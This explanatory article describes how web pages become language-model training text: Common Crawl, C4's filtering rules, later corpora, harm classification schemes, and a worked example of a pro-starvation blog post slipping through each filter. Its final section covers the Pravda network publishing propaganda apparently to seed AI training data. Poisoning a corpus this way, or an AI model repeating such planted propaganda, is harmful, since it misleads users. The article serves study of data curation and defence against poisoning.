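# Harmful Content in Web-Scraped Training Data, and Why It Cannot Be Vetted by Hand

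## How web pages become training text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous collection of text called a corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web. One program copies the pages and others clean them, producing hundreds of millions or billions of documents, of which people have read only a tiny part. Some of those documents encourage self-harm or eating disorders, promote hatred of some group of people, or explain how to commit a crime. Cleaning removes only part of this material, and since nobody can read the whole corpus, nobody knows exactly what is in it. Researchers have tried to estimate how much harmful text remains and to build filters that find it, and they have trained models without it to see what changes. All of that work depends on how web pages are turned into training text.

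### Pretraining

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model works through the corpus and at each point tries to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe what the model produces as a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, that means lowering the quantity

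L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

and doing so across the whole corpus, usually in one pass or a few. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant and teach it to refuse some requests. They are small by comparison. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the base model took over 90% of all the computing, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

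The formula applies to all text in the same way, regardless of its quality or what a reader should do with it. A model trained on a forum post that praises extreme weight loss and a clinic's page that explains anorexia gets better at continuing both. It also learns to distinguish the two kinds of page, because the difference helps predict what comes next. But it has no built-in way to separate text it should imitate from text it should only learn about. People have to make that distinction, either by choosing what goes into the corpus beforehand or by correcting the model's behaviour afterwards.

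### Common Crawl

Copying a large part of the web takes money and expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers (programs that visit pages and save them), but most builders of open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007 that gives its copies away. Common Crawl says its archive holds over 300 billion pages. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts its size at roughly 10 petabytes and says that about 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from it. Hall also notes that the largest developers now seem to use their own crawlers instead. These developers treat their methods as trade secrets, so most of what outsiders know about web corpora comes from the open ones.

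Common Crawl releases its copies in snapshots. The latest contains 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, collected between 6 and 19 November, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). It takes up 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes) uncompressed. The crawler had visited about two thirds of the addresses before, and 767.9 million were new. (The organisation's home page advertises three to five billion new pages a month, well above this snapshot's total.) Combining several snapshots therefore produces many copies of the same pages, and much of the work of building a corpus goes into removing them.

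Each snapshot comes in a raw form, with the full code of every page, and in a text-only form. The text-only files are convenient, but Penedo and colleagues found that they keep too much boilerplate, such as menus, and that a model trained on text extracted from the raw files does better than one trained on the text-only files.

### The making of C4

The best-documented corpus from this source is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built it at Google to train a model called T5, and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They started with Common Crawl's text-only output for April 2019. Common Crawl was producing around 20 terabytes of such text a month, most of it gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language. They wrote a short set of rules to extract readable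 English from it.

- They kept a page only if langdetect, a free language-detection program, gave at least a 0.99 probability that it was in English.
- They kept a line only if it ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. Menus and buttons rarely do.
- They dropped lines of fewer than three words, and then whole pages of fewer than five sentences.
- They dropped any page with the phrase "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill an unfinished page.
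- They dropped any page with a curly bracket, since curly brackets are common in computer code and almost unknown in ordinary prose. They also cut every line that mentioned Javascript, because so many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- They dropped any page that contained even one word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
- Where the same run of three sentences occurred more than once in the corpus, they kept one copy and threw away the others.

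A computer can apply all of these without understanding what a page means, which is why the method works at this scale. However, running Google's published scripts cost outsiders thousands of dollars.

Penedo and colleagues later measured several of the rules separately on the same April 2019 crawl, after some basic filtering of their own. The line-ending rule removed around 30% of all tokens, the word-length filter 4.3%, and the curly-bracket rule 2.8%. The placeholder and Javascript rules each removed less than half a percent. The line-ending rule also improved scores the most on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage.

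The rules were meant to select clean prose. Only the word list targets offensive or harmful content, and it matches single words, so it also removes many harmless pages, some of them medical. A page that presents starvation as an achievement passes every rule if it is written in tidy English sentences and contains no listed word.

### How large C4 is

Two years after C4's release, Dodge and colleagues audited it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and published it in three versions so that others could see what the cleaning had removed.

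| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before any other cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

The first step cuts the number of pages by 64% and the number of tokens by 86%. Tokens fall further because the rules about lines also trim the pages that survive. Between the second version and the third, the word list removes only about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the rejected pages averaged around 1,400 tokens and the accepted ones around 430. Long pages were probably rejected more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

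Some published figures for C4 need careful reading. The audit's text refers to 365 million "domains", but its table shows that these are documents, meaning single pages. The table must be right, because Common Crawl's whole November 2026 snapshot has six times as many pages but comes from under 35 million registered domains. Token counts also vary with how the text is split. Dodge and colleagues count 156 billion tokens with a tool that splits text roughly into words, whereas Penedo and colleagues give 172 billion for the same corpus. Raffel and colleagues put its size at about 750 gigabytes, against 305 gigabytes in the audit. The lower figure works out at less than two bytes per word, so it presumably refers to compressed files.

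The audit also gives an idea of what a corpus looks like when filtering rules, rather than people at Google, select its pages. The largest single source in C4 was a patent website, and some of its patents were machine-translated from other languages. More than 58,000 pages came from the US military. About 51% of a sample of pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

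### From C4 to current corpora

Google trained T5 and later the Switch Transformer on C4; in 2021 these were two of the largest English language models. Meta trained its first Llama model partly on C4. The corpus remains a standard reference, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the example of a filtered version of Common Crawl. But it is far too small for a current model. Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), about 100 to 250 times the size of C4. C4 matters today mainly because it is the corpus for which outsiders have the data, the filtering rules and an audit.

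Some of its rules are still in use. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, uses several of them but omits the one about line endings, which Hugging Face thought discarded too much text. The company started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. A blocklist of adult websites, an English test and some checks for quality and repetition left roughly 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to the 15 trillion in the published corpus. The corpus has since grown, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives its size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens.

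Penedo and colleagues chose their filtering rules by training more than 70 small models on differently filtered data and keeping the rules that raised scores on eight standard tests of common sense, school science and general knowledge. None of these tests checks whether a model produces harmful text, so there was no particular reason to expect a rule that removed only harmful pages to raise the scores.

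The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once. This deleted as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots but, to the team's surprise, hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse than the 90% that was removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot. As a result, a page that stays online for years, harmful or not, can appear in FineWeb many times.

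The Allen Institute for AI's first corpus, Dolma, contained 3.7 billion web pages and 2.18 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, according to *OLMo* (2024). For its successor, Dolma 3, the team started with 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Filtering rules similar to those of C4 and FineWeb cut this to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies. Removing these and near-copies left 9.7 billion documents, or about one in 26 of the original number. Adding academic papers, code and some smaller sources brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens.

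The team trained on only part of the pool. It used small, fast classifiers (models that sort pages into classes) to divide the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to see which worked best. The final mixture had 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from 3.15 billion web pages. One of the topics is "Adult Content". Sorting pages by topic lets developers raise or lower the share of a whole subject, an option C4's makers did not have.

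Many projects now use datasets that others have already built instead of starting from the crawl. A.X K2, a model from the Korean company SKT, trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) names Nemotron-CC, a corpus that the chip maker Nvidia built from Common Crawl, as its main English web source, and FineWeb2 as a source for other languages. The Marin project, an open effort to build language models, has taken this approach further than most. Held described in September 2026 how its most recent large run gathered 152 open datasets with 18.71 billion raw documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, including code and mathematics as well as web pages. Most of that volume comes from a handful of organisations, including the Allen Institute, Nvidia and Hugging Face, whose large datasets derive from public archives such as Common Crawl. The Marin team removed 2.33 billion documents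 when it deduplicated the whole collection.

Two or three teams may process a web page before a model is trained on it. Reusing earlier work saves a lot of effort, but a harmful page that the first team missed will end up in every later corpus built from that team's data unless someone checks for it again.

The newest large corpus, Atlantic-CC, drops most of the fixed rules. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives a language model the raw code of a page and a written description of useful training data, and the model either turns the page into clean text or discards it. Running a large model over the entire web would cost too much, so three much smaller models are trained to copy its decisions, and they agree with it on 94.6% of the choices about what to keep. The resulting corpus, produced in December 2026, contains 17.1 trillion tokens.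 From the same pool of pages, the original method keeps 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used open pipeline with strict filters, and models trained on that text predict better. The method is clearly an advance for ordinary quality. It also suggests that developers will include much of the web that stricter pipelines discarded, and what they exclude will depend on what they write in the description.

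## What counts as harmful content

Anyone who wants to count or remove harmful pages must first decide which pages are harmful. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text* (2022), define harmful content as content that damages the emotional, psychological or physical well-being and safety of a person, a group or a society. They add that nobody can list every kind in advance, because harm depends heavily on the context, the writer and the target.

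Defining harmful content by its effects on people is hard to apply in a filter, which has only the text. The same description of an eating disorder might deter one reader and encourage another. People who build filters therefore judge the text itself, usually by whether it promotes harm or explains how to cause it. This approach also suits training data better, since the main worry is that a model will learn to write such pages, not that someone will read them.

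Some published definitions are much broader than others. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses "toxicity" for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable speech that might drive someone out of a conversation, which would exclude a polite page that recommends starvation. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) also counts spam and expressions of despair as harmful, so its definition would include a post by someone who feels hopeless, even if the post encourages nothing.

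### Four common confusions

Harmful text can be well written, so rules that select clean prose can miss it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) even estimated that pages promoting self-inflicted harm were more common in FineWeb than in raw Common Crawl. Keyword spam, by contrast, is worthless as training text but rarely hurts anyone.

Offensive words are also a poor guide to whether a text is harmful. A novelist, a comedian or a victim quoting an attacker may use them, while people who encourage one another to starve themselves often write affectionately and in coded language.

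Harmful content and illegal content only partly overlap. In the UK, intentionally encouraging or assisting a suicide can be a crime. *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), which the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote for online services that children are likely to use, is broader. It covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, whether or not the author meant any harm. Much harmful text is therefore legal to publish. Text can also be illegal without endangering its readers, as with a pirated cookbook. Laws also differ between the countries whose pages a crawler collects.

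Factual knowledge that people can misuse is the hardest of the four to separate from harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at helping with dangerous biology. These papers are often good science and do not promote anything harmful.

### Dangerous facts and harmful attitudes

A web page can be harmful because of the information it contains or the attitude it expresses. Working instructions for a crime contain harmful information. A forum post that treats starvation as an achievement may contain only facts that are also in a doctor's leaflet, but it can teach a model to talk about starvation with admiration.

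How well filtering works probably depends on whether it targets knowledge or a propensity. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so a model trained without them may never acquire it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write abuse or to go along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can presumably pick it up from many kinds of text. They speculate that this difference explains why they succeeded in filtering text related to biological weapons while teams that filtered toxic text had mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also treats removing dangerous capabilities and shaping a model's character as separate projects.

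Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, turned a similar distinction into explicit rules. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score texts from 0 to 10 on six features, and combined the scores into three tests:

- **Wording:** offensive vocabulary scores above 2.
- **Intention:** relevance to a harmful theme scores above 3, approval of the harm scores above 3, and approval exceeds neutrality (quoting, reporting or criticising) by more than 2.
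- **Instruction:** relevance to a harmful theme scores above 3, and either step-by-step procedure or detail that a reader could imitate scores above 4.

A poem in praise of anorexia could meet only the intention test, and a dry technical description only the instruction test. Zhang and colleagues asked four language models to apply one test at a time. On a dataset covering drugs, sexual content and self-harm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 90% of the texts that met the wording test, but only 30% of those that met the intention test and 20% of those that met the instruction test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as badly. Two open-weight models caught nearly all the instructions but also flagged a lot of harmless text. These results suggest that a model can detect nasty wording and still miss what a text recommends. Newer models may do better, and the exact percentages deserve some caution because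 the reference labels came from GPT-4.1's scores rather than from people.

### Safe, topical and toxic

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft classify web pages by their stance toward five harms. A safe page has nothing to do with any of them. A topical page discusses a harm without promoting it, and a toxic page promotes it, encourages it or gives instructions for it.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
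| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremism, criticism of violent ideologies | Promotion of racial hatred, endorsement of terrorism, targeted harassment |
| Ideological | Analysis of conspiracy theories, reporting on misinformation | Health disinformation, political radicalisation |
| Sexual | Clinical information, artistic nudity, education about consent | Graphic exploitation, material that makes non-consensual acts seem normal |
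| Illegal activities | Security awareness, debate about drug policy | Guides to fraud, promotion of illegal online markets |
| Self-inflicted | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romanticised suicide, pro-anorexia communities, instructions for substance abuse |

Each page gets a separate label for each harm. The main advantage of this scheme is its topical class, which covers pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, such as suicide-prevention articles. A filter with only two classes, safe and unsafe, tends to remove those articles along with the pages they were written to counter.

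The scheme does not distinguish degrees of harm within the toxic class, so a single approving remark and a long manual get the same label. It also puts dangerous facts and harmful attitudes in the same class, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to sort the toxic pages again. Mendu and colleagues describe the toxic class in terms of harmful intent, but instructions can be dangerous whatever their author intended.

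Mendu and colleagues also identify a difficult kind of topical page, the "reporting" page, which relays one party's hateful statement about another without endorsing it. Most of the words on such a page may be hateful, and the researchers attribute much of the error in their automatic labels to these pages.

### A scale from 0 to 5

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, grade severity instead. They instruct a language model to give each text the highest score that applies, with a short reason.

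| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for any audience, including children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, passing references to alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without professional backing, brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of self-harm |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could lead to harm, encouragement of self-harm |
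| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, promotion of harmful acts or instructions for them, disclosure of personal information |

The scale lets a developer choose a cut-off to suit the model, which the three-way scheme does not. But below 4, it largely ignores whether a text endorses the harm it mentions. A helpline's page that briefly mentions self-harm scores 3, the same as a page of ethnic stereotypes. Rather like a film rating, the scale measures how suitable a text is for a general audience, and plenty of text that is unsuitable for small children is valuable for training. There is also very little difference between encouraging self-harm (4) and promoting harmful acts (5).

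The worked example in the instructions is a sentence that calls for the overthrow of a corrupt government, and it scores 4. By that standard, a history archive full of revolutionary pamphlets would be rated fairly dangerous.

### Six hard cases

Self-harm pages strain both schemes. Going by the published wording, six common kinds of page would come out roughly as follows.

| Page | Safe, topical or toxic | 0 to 5 |
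|---|---|---|
| Clinical guideline | Topical | 3 if the mention is brief; otherwise unclear |
| News report of a suicide | Topical; unclear if it describes the method | 3; perhaps 5 if it describes the method |
| Recovery diary describing past behaviour | Topical; unclear if a reader could copy the behaviour | 3; perhaps 5 if a reader could copy the behaviour |
| Forum where users comfort and encourage one another | Unclear | 4 or 5 |
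| Post praising extreme dieting | Toxic | Anywhere from 2 to 5 |
| Novel | Unclear | Whatever its worst passage earns |

The clinical guideline is easy to classify under Mendu and colleagues' scheme, which names guidelines on eating disorders as topical. Ofcom also exempts recognised medical guidance. The guideline is harder to place on the severity scale, where a score of 3 covers brief mentions without detail and a score of 4 requires encouragement. It discusses self-harm at length and discourages it, so it fits neither score.

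For the news report and the diary, the amount of detail matters most. Ofcom accepts a limited mention of a suicide and a general account of living with an eating disorder. It treats either as harmful once it gives enough detail for a reader to copy, even if the author was trying to help. A diary that records exact weights or daily intake can be that detailed. Mendu and colleagues give no rule for a page that is neutral or hopeful but works as a set of instructions. Labeling such a page toxic seems safer, though this would also label some honest writing about recovery as toxic.

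The forum is harder to classify because both schemes label whole pages. Under the highest-score rule, one cruel reply decides the page's label even if fifty others are kind. Ofcom warns that harmful comments turn up in genuine recovery communities. But Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, argued in a response to Ofcom that regulation should reduce harm while preserving the support people find online. The same argument applies to a corpus, because a model might learn something useful from the kind replies. Labelling each post separately would solve most of this problem, but it would cost more.

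Mendu and colleagues treat extreme dieting as toxic. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation together make up 91% of the cases they report for toxic self-inflicted content. The inclusion of suicidal ideation is odd, since a person who describes such thoughts is not necessarily encouraging anyone. Maini and colleagues do not mention eating disorders in their scoring instructions, so a dieting post could score 2 as mild medical advice or 5 as promotion of a harmful act. Ofcom lists extreme dieting as harmful but excludes religious fasting. None of the three says exactly where a strict diet becomes an extreme one.

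A novel may give its most persuasive lines to a character whom the book as a whole condemns. Mendu and colleagues make an exception for artistic nudity but not for fiction about self-harm. Ofcom counts content that romanticises self-harm as harmful in any format, including stories. Most readers would probably classify a serious novel about self-harm as topical, but only after reading all of it.

### How far experts agree

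To test their scheme, Mendu and colleagues had two in-house experts, each with over five years' experience of assessing harmful content, label 491 web pages independently. Their agreement came to 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

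The correction for chance matters because harmless pages are so common. Suppose two people each label 95% of pages safe at random, without reading them. They will agree on about 90% of pages, but their alpha will be around zero.

An alpha of 0.77 therefore means that the experts disagreed 23% as often as chance would predict, not that they agreed on 77% of the pages. If the three classes were equally common, chance would produce disagreement on two thirds of the pages, so the experts would have differed on about 15%, or roughly 75 of the 491. Mendu and colleagues call this high agreement. Under a stricter rule of thumb common in the social sciences, alpha should be at least 0.8, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

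The pages were probably harder to label than average, since Mendu and colleagues picked most of them for their connection with the five harms. But both experts worked for the same company and followed the same guidelines, which they refined as they discussed their disagreements, so two strangers would presumably agree less. The agreement figure also combines all five harms, and only 12 of the pages were toxic for self-inflicted harm, so it is very weak evidence of how reliably experts can recognise a pro-anorexia page.

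Agreement is also not the same as being right. Two people can apply a bad definition very consistently.

### Whose standard

No single definition of harmful content suits everyone. Mendu and colleagues studied only English pages, and they acknowledge that their scheme misses offences specific to one culture, such as a page recommending head massages, which could offend people who regard the head as sacred. Derczynski and colleagues cite a study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. They argue that the people who suffer most from abuse should have the most say in defining it. The definition also depends on the model's purpose, since a homework helper for children and a tool for eating-disorder clinicians should not be trained on the same pages.

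A developer still has to decide what to exclude, because every page either goes into the corpus or stays out. A developer who declines to define harm in effect defines it as whatever the word list and quality rules happen to remove.

Some classifications are also uncontroversial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for material such as child sexual abuse content and bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that none of them gains from having it in a corpus. Diet forums and recovery diaries will always be harder to classify. For those, a developer can at least publish its definition of harmful content and keep the labels with the pages, so that the builders of the homework helper and the clinicians' tool can each decide what to filter out.

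## How harmful pages enter a corpus and survive cleaning

Suppose that in March 2019 someone publishes a 600-word post on a personal blog. It describes eating very little as a form of self-discipline, praises readers who manage it and urges them to keep going. The writing is fluent and friendly, with no insults or swearing. Under Mendu and colleagues' scheme, the post is toxic for self-inflicted harm. It could reach a language model through the same steps that real web pages go through.

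### How the crawler finds the post

Common Crawl can copy a page only if it knows the address. Common Crawl's *April 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019) lists where it looked for new addresses for the snapshot behind C4. It used sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers, and the feeds that announce new posts. Most blogging software produces a feed automatically, so the crawler could find a post even if nobody had linked to it. Common Crawl also followed links up to three steps from the home pages of 60 million high-ranking sites, and sampled a billion links from the previous month's crawl. Of the 2.5 billion pages in the snapshot, 750 million were new to the archive.

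Known addresses far outnumber the pages that the crawler fetches. The list held 25 billion in August 2023, according to Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, a study from the Mozilla Foundation that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff. A single crawl takes roughly a tenth of that. To choose, Common Crawl ranks each domain by its harmonic centrality:

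H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over all other domains u

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links from domain u to domain v. A domain that links directly to the blog adds 1 to the blog's score, and a domain two steps away adds ½. If five domains linked directly to the blog and 200 were two steps away, the blog would score 105. Every page on the blog gets this score, and the crawler can take more pages from the blog if the score is higher.

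Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than Google's PageRank, because spammers gain less from building networks of sites that link to one another. But a link counts the same whether its author admires the target or condemns it. A newspaper article that criticises a pro-anorexia blog and links to it makes the crawler more likely to copy the blog.

Sebastian Nagel, Common Crawl's main engineer, described the final selection of pages in a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The program starts with a page's score and adds a small amount for each day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It then subtracts a small amount for each day since it last saw a link to the page, and a penalty for past errors. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the page is about. Pages below a threshold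 drop out, and each site has a maximum number of pages. A new post on a modest blog has a reasonable chance of being selected, if not in one month then in a later one.

Where the author publishes matters more. Facebook and other big social media platforms block the crawler, so the same text in a Facebook group would probably never reach the archive.

### Why Common Crawl keeps it

Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech and similar material in its archive so that researchers can study it, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). Common Crawl's director told Baack that "the pages we removed might be of value to downstream users". For example, a researcher measuring hate speech in a particular country needs the hateful pages, and one studying pro-anorexia communities would need the blog post. The director also thought that people who want to change a model's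 behaviour should do so when they use the data, not by removing pages from the archive.

Leaving harmful text in the crawl is a sensible policy for an archive. Much of what outsiders know about such text in web corpora comes from studies that would have been impossible if Common Crawl had removed it first. The organisation had only three employees when Baack collected his material, and to remove harmful text it would have had to choose one definition of harm for every user.

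The policy relies on other people to filter the data well, and Baack found that they often did not. The filters behind the most popular versions mainly targeted pornography and boilerplate such as menus. Developers of language models have become the archive's main users, although it was not designed for them. Baack suggests that Common Crawl publish toxicity evaluations and that dedicated organisations take on the filtering. Labelling harmful pages would let researchers keep them and developers drop them. In 2025 Common Crawl added labels made by IBM, which mark a page's quality and whether it concerns subjects such as medicine, education or technology. The diet post might well be labelled as high quality.

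Spam is an exception to the policy. Staff watch for networks of junk pages and intervene manually because these networks, unlike a single small harmful blog, can trap the crawler until they fill most of a snapshot.

The author might later recover and delete the post. Future snapshots would lack it, but the April copy would remain. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who runs Common Crawl, says that the organisation cannot edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for a removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Skrenta was answering an article in *The Atlantic* about news publishers, but the same limit applies to any page. Deleting the post would also not remove it from corpora that developers had already built.

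### The post meets C4's rules

The post now faces the cleaning rules that Google's engineers wrote for C4.

| Rule | Effect on the post |
|---|---|
| At least 0.99 probability of English | It passes, as ordinary English prose |
| Lines must end in punctuation | The paragraphs stay; the title and menu go |
| At least three words a line and five sentences a page | It passes easily |
| No "lorem ipsum" and no curly brackets | It contains neither |
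| No lines that mention Javascript | At most, a warning from the blog software goes |
| No word from the blocklist | It contains none |
| No repeated runs of three sentences | It stays; if other sites have copied it, one copy stays |

Some of these rules could even make the post worse by removing its warnings and leaving the encouragement. A heading that warns readers about eating disorders probably has no full stop, so the line-ending rule would delete it. If the blogging platform shows the same three-sentence helpline notice above thousands of posts, the repetition rule would leave only one copy in the whole corpus.

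Shutterstock made the word list for a different purpose. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company, which sells stock images, used it to filter the suggestions in its search box. It chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question works well for a single word that appears without context. But most of the list concerns pornography, and a post about food, weight and willpower need not contain any of those words.

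### Why the rules were so crude

One of C4's creators described the project to Orr in July 2022, as reported in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. Nine engineers were developing the T5 model, and none of them was "the dataset person". They wanted a corpus that outsiders could use, so Google's lawyers had to approve it. The lawyers ruled out Google's own crawl, over which the company may have had more control, so the engineers turned to Common Crawl. The lawyers also prevented them from releasing the corpus itself, so Google published scripts instead.

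Google would not let the team release its own exclusion list, and the engineers did not want to write one because they were uncomfortable deciding what counted as good web content. Using a public list left that decision to someone else. The creator called this "the best bad option" and the filtering "bone-headed", but the corpus was clean enough for T5 to do well on standard language tests, which was one of the main goals. The creator also thought that a good dataset required careful curation by hand, which would have been a long project beyond the team's means.

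This is one person's recollection from about three years later, but it fits the published rules. It suggests that the team knew the word list's weaknesses and accepted them, and that later developers who treated C4 as carefully cleaned trusted it more than its makers did.

### What reporters found in C4

In April 2023, *The Washington Post* ranked the websites in C4 by the amount of text each supplied. Two of its journalists explain the method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, who had rebuilt C4, first gave the journalists the 1,000 largest sites. These held only 8% of the tokens, so the journalists asked for the full list of 15.7 million sites. They sorted about 10 million of them into categories using data from Similarweb, a web analytics firm. Many of the remaining sites had gone offline.

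Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Google's patent site supplied the most tokens in the corpus, 0.46% of the total, followed by Wikipedia with 0.19%. A white supremacist forum ranked 27,505th, and a message board known for conspiracy theories ranked 484,297th. The corpus also contained pornography and half a million personal blogs, and the diet post would be among the blogs.

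A forum notorious for organised harassment supplied 0.00004% of the tokens in a corpus of 156 billion. That is about 62,000 tokens, or nearly 150 web pages of average length.

The ranking covers sites rather than pages, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Some threads on a hate forum are harmless, and a harmful post on a large blogging platform counts toward the platform's total. C4 had an average of only 23 pages per site, so even a complete list of notorious sites would miss many isolated posts.

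The journalists also found 72,000 mentions of "swastika", which is on the blocklist. If the rule had worked as Google described, there should have been almost none. Some could be plurals, or the search may have covered a version of C4 without the word filter, but neither Storybench nor Orr explains the figure.

### Why quality filters do not help

Many developers add a filter for quality, often by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a reference language model. If L is the quantity that pretraining lowers and T is the number of tokens in the text, then

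perplexity = exp(L / T)

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50 on that text. A reference model trained on Wikipedia has low perplexity on text that resembles an encyclopaedia and high perplexity on lists of keywords.

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) tested whether this also removes harmful pages. They took 1% of the files in Common Crawl's late-2020 snapshot, which gave them 5.8 million pages in the language they studied, and divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity. They then counted sexual and hateful terms and ran two hate speech detectors, HateSonar (an older statistical classifier) and Delimit (a neural network trained on social media posts).

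| Pages flagged for | High-quality third | Low-quality third | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.08% | 1.98% | 0.73% |
| 3 or more hateful terms | 6.19% | 8.26% | 6.38% |
| Hate speech, according to Delimit | 5.77% | 5.66% | 5.24% |
| Hate speech, according to HateSonar | 3.47% | 5.09% | 4.02% |

The most sexual pages almost disappear from the high-quality third. Hate speech is about as common there as in the whole sample, and slightly more common by Delimit's count. Delimit flagged more pages in both the lowest and highest thirds than in the middle third, where the rate works out to about 4.3%. Sexual pages probably drop out more than hate speech because pornographic sites often consist of keywords and titles, whereas people can express hatred in well-written sentences.

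These are counts of flagged pages, and nobody checked how many were truly hateful. Luccioni and Viviano noticed that many of the pages Delimit flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. A well-written history of racism might also set off a detector, so some of the flagged pages in the high-quality third may discuss hate rather than express it. But detectors also miss hateful content. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared white supremacist posts with ordinary ones and found that online platforms often overlook conspiracy theories and racial grievances.

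Luccioni and Viviano did not look for self-harm, so their results apply to the diet post only by analogy. A chatty blog differs from Wikipedia and might land in the middle third, but it would still look much more like good prose than a page of search keywords does. A developer who wanted to exclude it by perplexity would also have to discard a great deal of ordinary personal writing.

Filters that learn quality from popularity have a different weakness, because harmful pages can be popular too. The makers of Pile-CC, another filtered version of Common Crawl, trained their classifier to prefer pages like those that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. As Baack points out, those users include toxic communities, whose votes also counted. A page shared on a pro-anorexia forum and upvoted by three members could have served as an example of good writing.

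### Sites built for crawlers

Some people now publish pages mainly so that machines will collect them, unlike the blogger in this example, who wrote for human readers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to produce propaganda. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, cite an estimate that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, concludes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models.

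DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. The whole archive held 37 of its articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to copy because its sitemap lists its articles for crawlers. Even if all 40,000 had been in the November 2025 snapshot, they would have made up only about one page in 57,000. They could still matter on narrow subjects that few other sites cover.

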